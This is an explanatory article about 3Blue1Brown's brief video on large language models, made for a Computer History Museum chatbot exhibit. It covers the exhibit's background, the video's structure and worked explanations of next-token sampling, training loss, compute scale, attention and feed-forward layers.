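# "Large Language Models explained briefly", 3Blue1Brown's video for the Computer History Museum

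## The museum exhibit, its visitors and what the video contains

"Large Language Models explained briefly" is an animated video, just under eight minutes long, about how chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers. Grant Sanderson made it for "Chatbots Decoded: Exploring AI", an exhibit at the Computer History Museum (2024) in Mountain View, California, and released it on 20 November 2024, the day the exhibit opened. These chatbots run on a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece.

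Sanderson graduated from Stanford with a mathematics degree in 2015 and has since run 3Blue1Brown, a YouTube channel on higher mathematics with more than eight million subscribers. He animates most of its lessons with manim, a programming library he wrote.

### The exhibit and the commission

The museum sped up its plans to take advantage of the public's interest in ChatGPT in November 2022. Marc Weber, one of the curators, told TechChannel that the public's reaction was like a dam bursting (*Artificial Intelligence Is Already History, According to New Silicon Valley Exhibit*). The chairman of the trustees wrote in the museum's annual report, *Sharing Our Collection* (2025), that the work took "just over a year".

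The museum designed the exhibit, which fills 2,000 square feet (about 186 square metres), for visitors of high-school age and above. It holds more than 30 artifacts, including talking toys and a prototype of the first Amazon Echo. Visitors can also try two historical chatbots. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s, uses fixed rules to turn a person's statements back into questions. A.L.I.C.E., a web chatbot from 2001, matches what people type against stored patterns. The main attraction is Ameca, a humanoid robot by the British firm Engineered Arts. The museum says it converses in eight languages using large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Marc Etkind, the museum's chief executive, told Byrd (2026) in *Behind the Digital Revolution* that the robot was "our most popular exhibit". TechChannel reported that the exhibit was expected to run for two years, and the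 museum's web page *Exhibits at the Museum* lists it among the exhibits that visitors can see.

Less is public about Sanderson's part. The museum announced that it had collaborated with 3Blue1Brown on the animation, and the online exhibit's credits list the channel as "Explainer / Animator". In his YouTube description, which the blog post *A video* (2025) reproduces, Sanderson says that he made the video for an exhibit at the museum and that viewers fund "these lessons" directly, in place of sponsored advertising. The plural suggests that he means the channel's income in general, so the museum may still have paid for this lesson. No account of a fee, a contract or a brief for the script has come to light. In the Computer History Museum's *Behind the Scenes*, the curators discuss a stuffed parrot and their eBay purchases, but not the animation.

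In the museum's online version of the exhibit, the video comes after material on the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where researchers named artificial intelligence, the decades of rule-based programs, and the rise of neural networks after 2012. It appears beside the text on the transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and on the release of ChatGPT in 2022. An interview clip with one of the transformer's inventors is directly below it. The surrounding panels also discuss whether chatbots understand anything and whose labour goes into them.

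### Six terms

Visitors who go through the online exhibit in order will have read the museum's short definitions of a neural network and of training before reaching the video. Sanderson uses such terms with little or no definition, and a newcomer needs to know what six of them mean.

A *language model* assigns probabilities to text. *Introduction to Large Language Models*, a set of course notes from Loyola Marymount University, uses the usual notation P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁) for the probability that wₙ comes next, given everything before it. A model that gives this probability for every candidate wₙ can continue any text one piece at a time.

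The function that computes these probabilities is a *neural network*, a web of simple units in layers, each of which passes numbers on to the next layer. One unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number (the bias) and applies a simple function f to the total:

output = f(w · x + b)

With inputs of 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 0.3, the total is 1 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.3. A common choice of f keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, so the output here is 0.3. With a bias of −0.3, it would be 0. If f were linear, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

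The weights and biases are the network's *parameters*. Sanderson compares them to dials on a very big machine. Their values determine how the model behaves, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

A *token* is the unit of text that a model predicts. Sanderson says "word" throughout, which is close enough for common English words. Most developers build the list of tokens by starting with single characters, merging the most common adjacent pair into a new token, and repeating until the list is as long as they want. Frequent words end up whole, while a rarer one such as "unbelievably" might split into "un", "believ" and "ably". GPT-2, released in 2019, had about 50,000 tokens, and current models typically have between 100,000 and 260,000. Sanderson's "all possible next words" are therefore a list of roughly that length.

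A network computes only with numbers, so it represents each token as a *vector*, a list of numbers, often thousands of them in a large model. Training tends to give similar vectors to tokens that appear in similar contexts. Sanderson says "long list of numbers" for most of the video and uses "vector" once, near the end, without comment.

*Training* sets the model's parameters. They start at random, and an algorithm adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions improve. Engineers refer to using the trained model as inference. During inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model only calculates, so answering one question takes far less computing than training did.

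### The running order

The times below follow Curatube's *Large Language Models explained briefly*, an unofficial timed transcript.

| Starts at | Lasts | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 44 s | A film script with the AI's reply torn off, and a machine that could complete it |
| 0:44 | 44 s | Probabilities for all possible next words, and random choice among them |
| 1:28 | 1 min 41 s | Learning from text by adjusting the parameters |
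| 3:09 | 38 s | The amount of computation |
| 3:47 | 27 s | Human feedback |
| 4:14 | 2 min 14 s | Chips that calculate in parallel, and the transformer |
| 6:28 | 37 s | Behaviour that nobody set by hand and that is hard to explain |
| 7:05 | 53 s | Pointers to longer material |

Sanderson introduces the main idea with an opening story. He asks the viewer to imagine finding a short film script in which a person asks an AI assistant a question, but the assistant's reply has been torn off. The finder also has a machine that can take any text and predict a sensible next word. The finder feeds in the script, adds the predicted word to it, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In the written version of the lesson, the half-finished reply describes "a semiconductor device", and the machine adds "used" and then "to". Sanderson tells the viewer that anyone who talks to a chatbot is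 watching this procedure. He introduces the term "large language model" only after this story, at 0:37.

The video spends the most time on the transformer. It spends a combined 2 minutes 19 seconds on learning from text and the computation behind it, and 27 seconds on human feedback, although Sanderson calls that later training "just as important". In the last 53 seconds, he refers curious viewers to his longer series on deep learning and to a recorded talk he had just posted. He gave the video the subtitle "And then much less briefly" on his mailing list that day.

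### What the setting explains

Sanderson gives no reasons for the script's design in the video or its description, so any link between the design and the museum is an inference, though a plausible one. The museum wanted an animation to make the subject accessible to all its visitors, the youngest of them in high school. Kirsten Tashev, who directed the exhibit, described the aim as bridging "the gap between makers and users" in San José Spotlight's *Computer History Museum unveils new AI exhibit featuring chatbots*. Visitors come across the screen between a robot and a case of talking dolls. They have not prepared for a lesson and may leave at any moment.

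Several choices suit museum visitors. The narration contains no formulas. Sanderson starts with something most visitors know, a typed question and a reply, and defines a large language model within 40 seconds. He asks viewers to imagine doing a billion additions and multiplications every second, then has them guess whether the arithmetic of training would take a year or 10,000 years at that speed before he reveals the answer. Viewers also need no earlier lesson, although on the channel's website *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) comes directly after a lesson on the calculus of backpropagation, the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters. Sanderson names backpropagation once and describes only its effect, which is to make the true next word a little more likely and the others a little less.

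The exhibit doesn't explain everything about the video, though. By November 2024 Sanderson had already published three long chapters on language models, and a short introduction for newcomers would have made sense on YouTube without any exhibit. The closing words, addressed to "a new viewer" of the channel, suit people at home better than people in a gallery. The museum setting probably explains the video's level and length better than any single sentence in it.

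The spoken version calls its imaginary device a "powerful magical machine", and the word "magical" fits poorly with the exhibit. Weber told TechChannel of the technology as a whole, "It's not magic", and called it a reflection of the people who make and train it. The word does little harm, since Sanderson soon replaces the magical machine with a "sophisticated mathematical function". Justin Sun's text adaptation describes the machine only as powerful.

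Sun's other changes are small. He names GPT-4 as an example of the larger models that came after GPT-3, where Sanderson says only "larger models". He writes that the lists of numbers "communicate", where Sanderson says they "talk". He omits Sanderson's remark near the end that the generated words are "uncannily fluent, fascinating, and even useful". He also changes the meaning slightly by writing that each list of numbers "must" somehow encode the meaning of its word, where Sanderson says, more cautiously, that it "may".

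### Uptake

The video soon reached a larger audience on YouTube than the museum could provide. The museum counted 94,170 visitors to all its exhibits in fiscal year 2025, and Byrd puts the figure at more than 100,000 a year. By August 2026 the video had 7.1 million views and 193,000 likes on YouTube, according to Awesome Papers' *Top videos*, a ranking based on YouTube's own data. The first of Sanderson's longer chapters on language models had 11 million views and the second had 4.4 million, though both had been online seven months longer. The brief video averaged about 340,000 views a month, compared with roughly 390,000 for the first chapter.

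University teachers also use the video, with students well beyond the museum's minimum level. In spring 2025 it was listed first among the recommended readings for the opening week of Calvin University's *Intro to Generative Modeling*, a unit for students who can already train a simple neural network. The course used 3Blue1Brown's more detailed articles two weeks later. Durham University's advice page *Generative AI* recommends Sanderson's "beautifully illustrated introduction" along with Sun's text version.

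Journalists paid more attention to the exhibit than to the video. The museum counted 7,491 media hits for its publicity campaign, and *The New York Times* ran a feature in April 2025. The articles in San José Spotlight and TechChannel cover the robot, the old chatbots and the toys but don't mention the video.

No published evaluation of whether people learn what Sanderson wants to teach them in the video has come to light. The museum surveyed visitors about the exhibit as a whole, asking whether they agreed that it had helped them understand chatbots and AI, and whether the visit had made them want to learn more about computing. None of the survey statements in its annual report concerns the animation, and the visitors it quotes there praise the replica of ELIZA and the chance to see AI chips "in real life". Even strong agreement would not show how much the eight-minute video contributed,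 because visitors also saw the rest of the exhibit, including a talking robot. The view counts and reading lists are evidence that people find the video worth watching and assigning, but showing what they learn from it would require testing viewers before and after they watch.

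## Next-word prediction, pretraining and the amount of computation

Sanderson's torn film script closely matches what the software behind a chatbot does. For each reply, the software goes through these steps:

1. It starts with a text that sets up a conversation between a user and an AI assistant.
2. It adds the user's message.
3. It runs the model on the whole text and gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
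4. It picks one token at random, so that a token with probability 0.3 comes up three times in ten.
5. It adds that token to the end of the text and goes back to step 3.

Sanderson doesn't explain how the loop ends. The vocabulary includes a special token that marks the end of a reply. The model gives this token a probability like any other, and the software stops generating text when it picks this token.

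Each round produces one token, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 runs of the model.

In the brief video, Sanderson says that this is "exactly what's happening" when someone uses a chatbot. Sanderson and Sun (2024) write "essentially what's happening" in *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, the first of the longer chapters. "Essentially" is more accurate, because many chatbots in late 2026 write pages of working before they reply, and their software can paste search results into the text as they write. The same loop produces every token the model writes, but the user may see only a small part of the text.

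### From scores to probabilities

The model's final calculation gives each token a score, which can be any positive or negative number. Engineers call these scores logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, so that every result is positive, and then divides each result by the total, so that they add up to 1. Most chatbots also divide the scores by a number T, the temperature, before this step. The probability of token i, with score zᵢ, is then

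pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + e^(z₂/T) + … + e^(zₙ/T))

where n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing by that total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Other temperatures give different probabilities for the same scores:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
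|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature favours the leading token, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. The formula doesn't work at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, but as T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1. Software therefore always picks the token with the highest score when the temperature is set to zero.

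The brief video covers all this in one remark, that the output "tends to look a lot more natural" if the software sometimes picks less likely words at random. Sanderson leaves softmax and temperature to the longer chapter. The remark is sound, since older models in particular tended to repeat themselves when the software always took the most likely token.

Random choice also explains why the same question rarely gets the same answer twice. If the top token had a probability of 0.67 at every step, the chance of picking it for 20 tokens in a row, roughly one sentence, would be about 1 in 3,000.

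### Whether the model is deterministic

Sanderson says the model "itself is deterministic", even though a prompt typically gives a different answer each time. This means that, with fixed parameters, the same text always leads to the same probabilities. The answers vary only because of the random pick in step 4.

Random sampling isn't the whole explanation, because a chatbot's answers to the same prompt often vary even with the temperature set to zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. The company's engineers asked Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens and first diverged on the physicist's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New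 York City". After that point the texts differed, so the model was no longer working from the same input in every run.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Differences inside a model are usually far smaller, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

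One person's answer can depend on how busy the service is, even though no information passes between users. The server processes requests in batches of varying size, and the size of a batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. Many engineers had attributed the variation in answers to the way chips split a calculation among thousands of units that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the main reason. It repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result every time.

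When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But the calculations were slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the faster of their two versions took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built a similar mode on this work.

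Sanderson's sentence is therefore right about the model as a mathematical function, but not quite about the service people use. The simplification is harmless in an eight-minute introduction, because at ordinary temperatures random choice affects the output much more than rounding does.

### One training step

The model learns to give useful probabilities during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. As Sanderson describes it, a training program takes a passage of existing text, gives the model everything except the last word, and compares the model's prediction with the actual last word. The program then uses this comparison to adjust the model's parameters. Because the passage already contains the correct word, nobody has to label the text.

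To make the comparison precise, engineers use a number called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the true token)

If the model gave the true token a probability of 1, the loss is 0. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so a model pays heavily for treating the truth as nearly impossible. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-3's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly where an untrained model starts. The technical name for this loss is cross-entropy. It takes just one line of code, as Sanderson notes in *Reinventing Entropy*, though he gave it a lesson of its own in July 2026, *But what is Cross-Entropy?*

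The three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 show what an adjustment does. Suppose the second token is the true one. The model gave it a probability of 0.24, so the loss is 1.41. Each score has a slope, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that score. The slope is the token's probability minus 1 for the true token, and the token's probability for every other token. The slopes are therefore 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. Subtracting them from the scores, which is a step of size 1, gives 1.33, 1.76 and −0.09, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09. The true token's probability has risen from 0.24 to 0.55, and the loss has fallen to 0.60.

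Real training changes the scores only indirectly, because they are outputs of the network. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates a slope for every parameter. A second procedure, gradient descent, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope

The learning rate is usually far below 1, and the slopes are averages over a large batch of text, so a single step changes any one prediction much less than in the example. Sanderson uses "backpropagation" to refer to the whole adjustment, which is common shorthand.

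He is also slightly off when he says that the adjustment makes the model a little less likely to choose "all the other words". The wrong words lose probability as a group, but an individual one can gain. With a step of 0.1 instead of 1, the probability of the first token in the example falls from 0.665 to 0.638, while that of the third rises from 0.090 to 0.091. The third token's score falls, but the first token's score falls much more, and softmax redistributes the probability that the first token loses.

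A bigger simplification in the video is that only the last word of each passage is hidden. Sanderson and Sun (2024) correct this themselves in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, the second of the longer chapters. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in the passage at once. If each word in their eight-word example, "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest", is one token, the model predicts "fluffy" from "A", "blue" from "A fluffy", and so on up to "forest". That makes seven predictions, where the video's version has one. A technique called masking stops the model from looking ahead by preventing later tokens from influencing earlier ones.

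This saves a lot of work. GPT-3 handled passages of up to 2,048 tokens, so one run through the network gave about 2,000 predictions to learn from. It also explains Sanderson's remark that training uses "many, many trillions of examples". That number fits recent models if every predicted token counts as an example, but it would be far too high if an example were a whole passage of up to thousands of words. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from July 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on only 0.3 trillion.

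### Years of reading

Sanderson conveys the scale of pretraining with two comparisons, but neither the video nor the text version gives the numbers behind them. In the first, a person reading day and night would need over 2,600 years to read the text used to train GPT-3. A year has about 526,000 minutes, so reading GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens in 2,600 years would mean reading about 220 tokens a minute.

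That reading speed is believable if each token counts as a word. But a token of English text averages about three-quarters of a word, so the pace would be about 165 words a minute, rather slow for an adult. At 220 words a minute, the reading would take a little under 2,000 years. Sanderson may have treated tokens as words, as he does in the rest of the video, or assumed a slow reader. The comparison is right to within a factor of about 1.5 either way, which is good enough for its purpose.

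The Computer History Museum gives a different figure in its exhibit text, which says that today's models train on "more than a trillion words" and that reading so much would take "about 50,000 years nonstop". At 250 words a minute, however, reading a trillion words would take about 7,600 years, and 50,000 years of reading would cover about 6.6 trillion words. The curators may have calculated with a larger number than the one they printed, since another panel mentions "trillions of words". Large models released in 2024 had passed both of the museum's figures. At 220 tokens a minute, the training text of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 135,000 years to read.

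### Years of arithmetic

In the second comparison, someone performs a billion additions and multiplications every second. Sanderson says this person would need "well over 100,000,000 years" to do all the operations involved in training the largest language models. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 100 million years at that speed comes to about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

A simple rule makes it possible to check this against real models:

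training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation adds about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, or 10 million years at a billion operations per second. That is a tenth of Sanderson's figure. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same calculation gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 1.2 billion years. Both operation counts agree with the totals that OpenAI and Meta published.

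The claim therefore isn't true of GPT-3, the model in the reading comparison, but Sanderson was talking about "the largest" models. By November 2024, the computation needed to train those would have taken well over 100 million years at the rate he describes, so he could have said a billion years.

The amount of computation used in training has grown a great deal since then. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a *New York Times* article, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The table below adds Bhatia's figures for the other OpenAI models and Epoch's for Grok 4 to the results for GPT-3 and Llama, and converts them all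 into years at a billion operations a second.

| Model | Year | Training operations | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 570 years |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 160,000 years |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 million years |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 80 million years |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 670 million years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 billion years |
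| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 16 billion years |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | about 30 billion years |

The last two times are longer than the age of the universe, about 13.8 billion years. Bhatia stresses that his figures are estimates, because the big AI companies don't publish the details of how they train their models. The figure for Astra could be quite inaccurate without changing the comparison much. Sanderson gave only a lower limit, so his sentence is still true, but the limit is now about 300 times too low.

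Any fixed comparison of this kind will soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 25-fold in two years. Multiplying the total for Llama 3.1 405B by 25 gives 9.5 × 10²⁶, very close to the estimate for Astra. The energy needed to train the largest models is growing more slowly because chips are becoming more efficient, but Bhatia reports that it still doubles every year.

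To show what the extra computation achieves, he had three of OpenAI's older models continue the opening "Albert Einstein is known for". GPT-1 produced a rambling scene in which someone called Albert takes a phone call from a Veronica and then gets into the shower in his pyjamas. GPT-2 wrote something like an encyclopedia entry, but with many mistakes, such as that Einstein was born in Berlin (he was born in Ulm) and studied at the University of Vienna. GPT-3.5 wrote a short, mostly accurate summary that mentions E = mc² and the 1921 Nobel Prize. All three were predicting the next token, and the later ones did it much better. The test can't show how much of the improvement came from scale alone, because the models also learned from different texts, and OpenAI had trained the ChatGPT versions of GPT-3.5 further with human feedback.

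Producing one token with a trained model takes about two operations per parameter, or 350 billion for GPT-3. Sanderson's imaginary calculator would need about six minutes for each token and most of a day for a 200-token reply, compared with 10 million years for training.

Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI, can perform about a million billion operations a second, but a single H100 would still need roughly 30,000 years to train a model like Astra. If the work can be divided among them, 100,000 H100s running at full speed would take about four months.

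## Transformers in two minutes and in three chapters

Splitting training among thousands of processors helps only if they can work at the same time. Most language models before 2017 read a text one word at a time. To process the thousandth word, such a model needed its result for the 999th, so it couldn't work on both at once. In the brief video, Sanderson uses this problem to introduce the transformer, which can process all the words of a text together.

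His description of the transformer runs from 4:43 to 6:28. Each word first becomes a list of numbers. An operation called attention then lets these lists "talk to one another", so the numbers for "bank", for example, can shift towards the meaning "riverbank". A feed-forward network gives the model extra capacity to store patterns from its training. The lists go through these two operations many times, and a final function turns the last list into a probability for every possible next word.

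This outline is accurate, and the steps are in the right order, but viewers learn only that context changes the numbers for "bank". Sanderson explains in the longer chapters how the model calculates which words should change them, and by how much.

### The starting vector

A transformer contains a table with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-3's table has 50,257 vectors of 12,288 numbers each, about 618 million parameters in all.

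In Chapter 5, Sanderson and Sun show how such a vector could encode a word's meaning. They treat vectors as points in a space where some directions have a meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction that roughly corresponds to gender, and the difference between "king" and "queen" is similar. In the small model that Sanderson tried, the match was looser than this famous example suggests, and family words worked better. He also subtracted "cat" from "cats" and measured how well the number words lined up with the result. The scores rose steadily from "one" to "four", as if the direction measured how plural a word is.

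At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans, apart from information about its position. The model needs that information because attention alone is mostly unaffected by word order.

### How attention changes "bank"

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three grids of parameters, or matrices, to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", the model goes through these steps:

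1. It compares the query of "bank" with the key of each token by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results.
2. It divides each dot product by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key (128 in GPT-3). This stops long vectors from producing extreme scores.
3. It applies softmax, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight, adds up the results, and adds the total to the vector for "bank".

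In an invented example, each token's vector has two numbers, one for finance and one for rivers. "Bank" starts at (1, 1), equally close to both meanings. Keys have four entries, so √dₖ is 2. In the phrase "the river bank", the query for "bank" is (2, 2, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (−1, 1) |
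| bank | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |

Only "river" has a nonzero value, so the total change is 0.67 × (−1, 1) = (−0.67, 0.67). Adding it to (1, 1) gives about (0.33, 1.67), so the vector for "bank" now points mostly towards rivers. Sanderson is describing this weighted sum when he says that the lists "talk".

The Google researchers who introduced the transformer wrote the calculation for all tokens at once:

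Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V are grids of all the queries, keys and values, and QKᵀ contains every dot product between a query and a key. The formula is almost entirely matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly, and the results for all tokens can be computed at the same time.

One set of these matrices makes up an attention head. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer and adds up the changes they produce. Different heads can respond to different kinds of context. In Chapter 6, Sanderson and Sun note that "wizard" near "Harry" suggests Harry Potter, while "Queen" and "Sussex" suggest Prince Harry. In their main example, adjectives change the vector for "creature" in "a fluffy blue creature", but they stress that they made this example up. A real head's behavior is usually much harder to describe, and real vectors seldom have a single entry for rivers.

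### Whether transformers "soak it all in at once"

According to the brief video, transformers "soak it all in at once, in parallel" instead of reading text from start to finish. This describes well how a model processes a prompt or a training passage. The layers still have to run in order, because each one takes the previous layer's output as its input. GPT-3 therefore runs its 96 layers one after another, whether the passage has ten tokens or 2,000.

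Writing an answer still takes one run per token, because the model can't process a token that the software hasn't picked yet. Sanderson describes this loop at the beginning of the video and parallel processing more than four minutes later, but he doesn't connect the two. A viewer could easily conclude that the transformer also writes its answer all at once.

Although GPT-type models process tokens "all at once", masking lets information pass only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before applying softmax, which gives them a weight of zero. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" therefore receives nothing from "river". With the values in the example above, it would stay at (1, 1).

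The model can still use "river" to predict what follows. If the text continues "the bank of the river was", the vector for "was" can include information from both "bank" and "river", which could make "muddy" a more likely next word than "bankrupt". But Sanderson's explanation that "bank" changes with the context "surrounding it" is too broad for these models. In the text version, Sanderson and Sun give "river" and "jumped into" as the relevant context for "bank", but those words can affect its vector only if they come before it. Some other transformers use context on both sides. The original, designed for translation, processed the sentence to be translated without masking.

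Masking also helps explain why the model uses the last vector for its prediction, which the brief video mentions without giving a reason. With masking, only the last vector can receive information from the whole text. Sanderson and Sun illustrate this with a mystery novel that breaks off at "Therefore the murderer was". To predict the name, the model must gather the relevant clues in the vector for "was". GPT-3 couldn't do this with a whole novel, because its limit was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words.

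Masking is more important to a running chatbot than Sanderson and Sun suggest in Chapter 6, where they write that it matters less at that stage. Because masking stops later tokens from changing earlier vectors, the software can store the keys and values it has already calculated and reuse them for each new token. Otherwise, each new token could change every vector before it, and the model would have to process the whole text again.

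Long texts still require a lot of computation. With 2,048 tokens, one head has a grid of about 4.2 million possible scores, and masking rules out nearly half of them. A text 100 times as long has a grid 10,000 times as large. Sanderson and Sun mention, without giving details, that researchers have developed variations of attention to deal with this growth.

### The feed-forward layers

Feed-forward networks contain about 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, twice as many as the attention layers. In the brief video, Sanderson describes them in a single sentence of about 12 seconds. He says they provide "extra capacity" for storing patterns, which makes them sound like a supplement to attention.

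Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, the third of the longer chapters, show how such a layer could store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. The layer processes each vector separately:

new vector = x + W₂ · f(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the incoming vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and f turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose one direction represents the first name Michael and another the surname Jordan. An earlier attention layer has added the Michael direction to the vector for "Jordan". One row of W₁ is the sum of the two directions, so its dot product with this vector is 2. A bias of −1 reduces that to 1. For Michael Phelps, the dot product is 1, and the bias reduces it to 0.

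The matching column of W₂ is a direction that represents basketball. The layer multiplies this column by 1 for Michael Jordan and by 0 for Michael Phelps, so it adds basketball only to Jordan's vector. The column could also include the Chicago Bulls or the number 23. Each layer of GPT-3 has just under 50,000 such pairs of rows and columns.

Sanderson and Sun say that real models rarely store a fact in just one row and one column. The example shows what the arithmetic can do, but not where GPT-3 stores its knowledge of basketball. Still, it gives viewers a much clearer idea than the brief video does of what "store more patterns" could mean.

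Many newer models have several feed-forward networks in each layer and use only some of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. The brief video's description still fits these models, because each token's vector passes through attention and feed-forward layers in turn.

### The brief video and the longer chapters

| | Brief video | Chapters 5 to 7 |
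|---|---|---|
| Intended viewer | Museum visitors and other newcomers | People who want to follow the calculations |
| Length | Just under 8 minutes | Roughly 25 minutes each |
| Prior knowledge | None | Basic neural networks; some familiarity with vectors and matrices helps |
| Unit of text | Words | Tokens, though most examples treat them as whole words |
| Formulas | None | Softmax, attention and many matrix products |
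| Main examples | A torn film script; "bank" | "A fluffy blue creature"; Michael Jordan |
| Vectors in GPT-3 | No figure | 12,288 numbers each |
| Attention in GPT-3 | No figure | 96 layers of 96 heads, about 58 billion parameters |
| Feed-forward layers in GPT-3 | No figure | About 116 billion parameters |

A running count of GPT-3's parameters connects the longer chapters, but the brief video doesn't include one. Each attention head has four matrices of about 1.57 million parameters each, because Sanderson and Sun split the value matrix into two smaller ones. Multiplying by 96 heads per layer and 96 layers gives just under 58 billion. The feed-forward layers add 116 billion, and the tables that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into scores add another 1.2 billion. The total is about 175 billion, so viewers can see where nearly all of the model's parameters belong.

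The brief video does, however, cover more about training than the chapters do. At the end of Chapter 7, published in August 2024, Sanderson and Sun left the loss function, RLHF and scaling laws (how performance changes with a model's size and training data) to a later chapter. Less than three months later, the brief video outlined how a model learns from text and how human feedback then changes it. It doesn't explain scaling laws or name the loss function, but it shows newcomers that a chatbot needs more than a transformer.

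3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks* series page lists the brief video before Chapter 5, although Sanderson released it more than seven months after that chapter. The order makes sense because it gives viewers the whole outline before the details. But it also makes the difficulty uneven, since viewers go from calculus to a lesson without formulas and then to matrices.

Sanderson's *Visualizing transformers and attention* (2024), released on the same day as the brief video, is a recording of a talk he gave in Munich at Big Techday 24, an event run by the technology company TNG. TNG (2024) lists queries, keys, values and parallel processing among the talk's main topics, so the talk covers the mechanism that the brief video leaves out. Sanderson says in the brief video that he sometimes prefers his casual talks to his produced videos, and he lets viewers choose between the talk and the series.

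### The lessons of 2026

In April 2026, Sanderson was planning to return to the loss function with one video on cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining. Within two months, he had turned the plan into a three-part series, "Compression is Intelligence".

He released the first part, *Reinventing Entropy*, on 7 June. It begins with the question of how far text can be compressed, according to Boing Boing's *How Claude Shannon used his wife as a language model in 1950*. Shannon, the founder of information theory, had his wife Betty repeatedly guess the next letter in a book to estimate how predictable English is. Predictable text needs less storage. If a model gives the true next token a probability p, an ideal code based on that model needs −log₂ p bits for the token, which is one bit at a probability of 0.5 and two bits at 0.25. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it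 into fewer bits.

In the second part, *But what is Cross-Entropy?*, released on 16 July, Sanderson asks how many bits it takes to compress data when the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose a text contains three symbols with true probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The best possible code uses an average of 1.5 bits per symbol. A code based on the wrong probabilities, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, uses an average of 1.75 bits, and this average is the cross-entropy.

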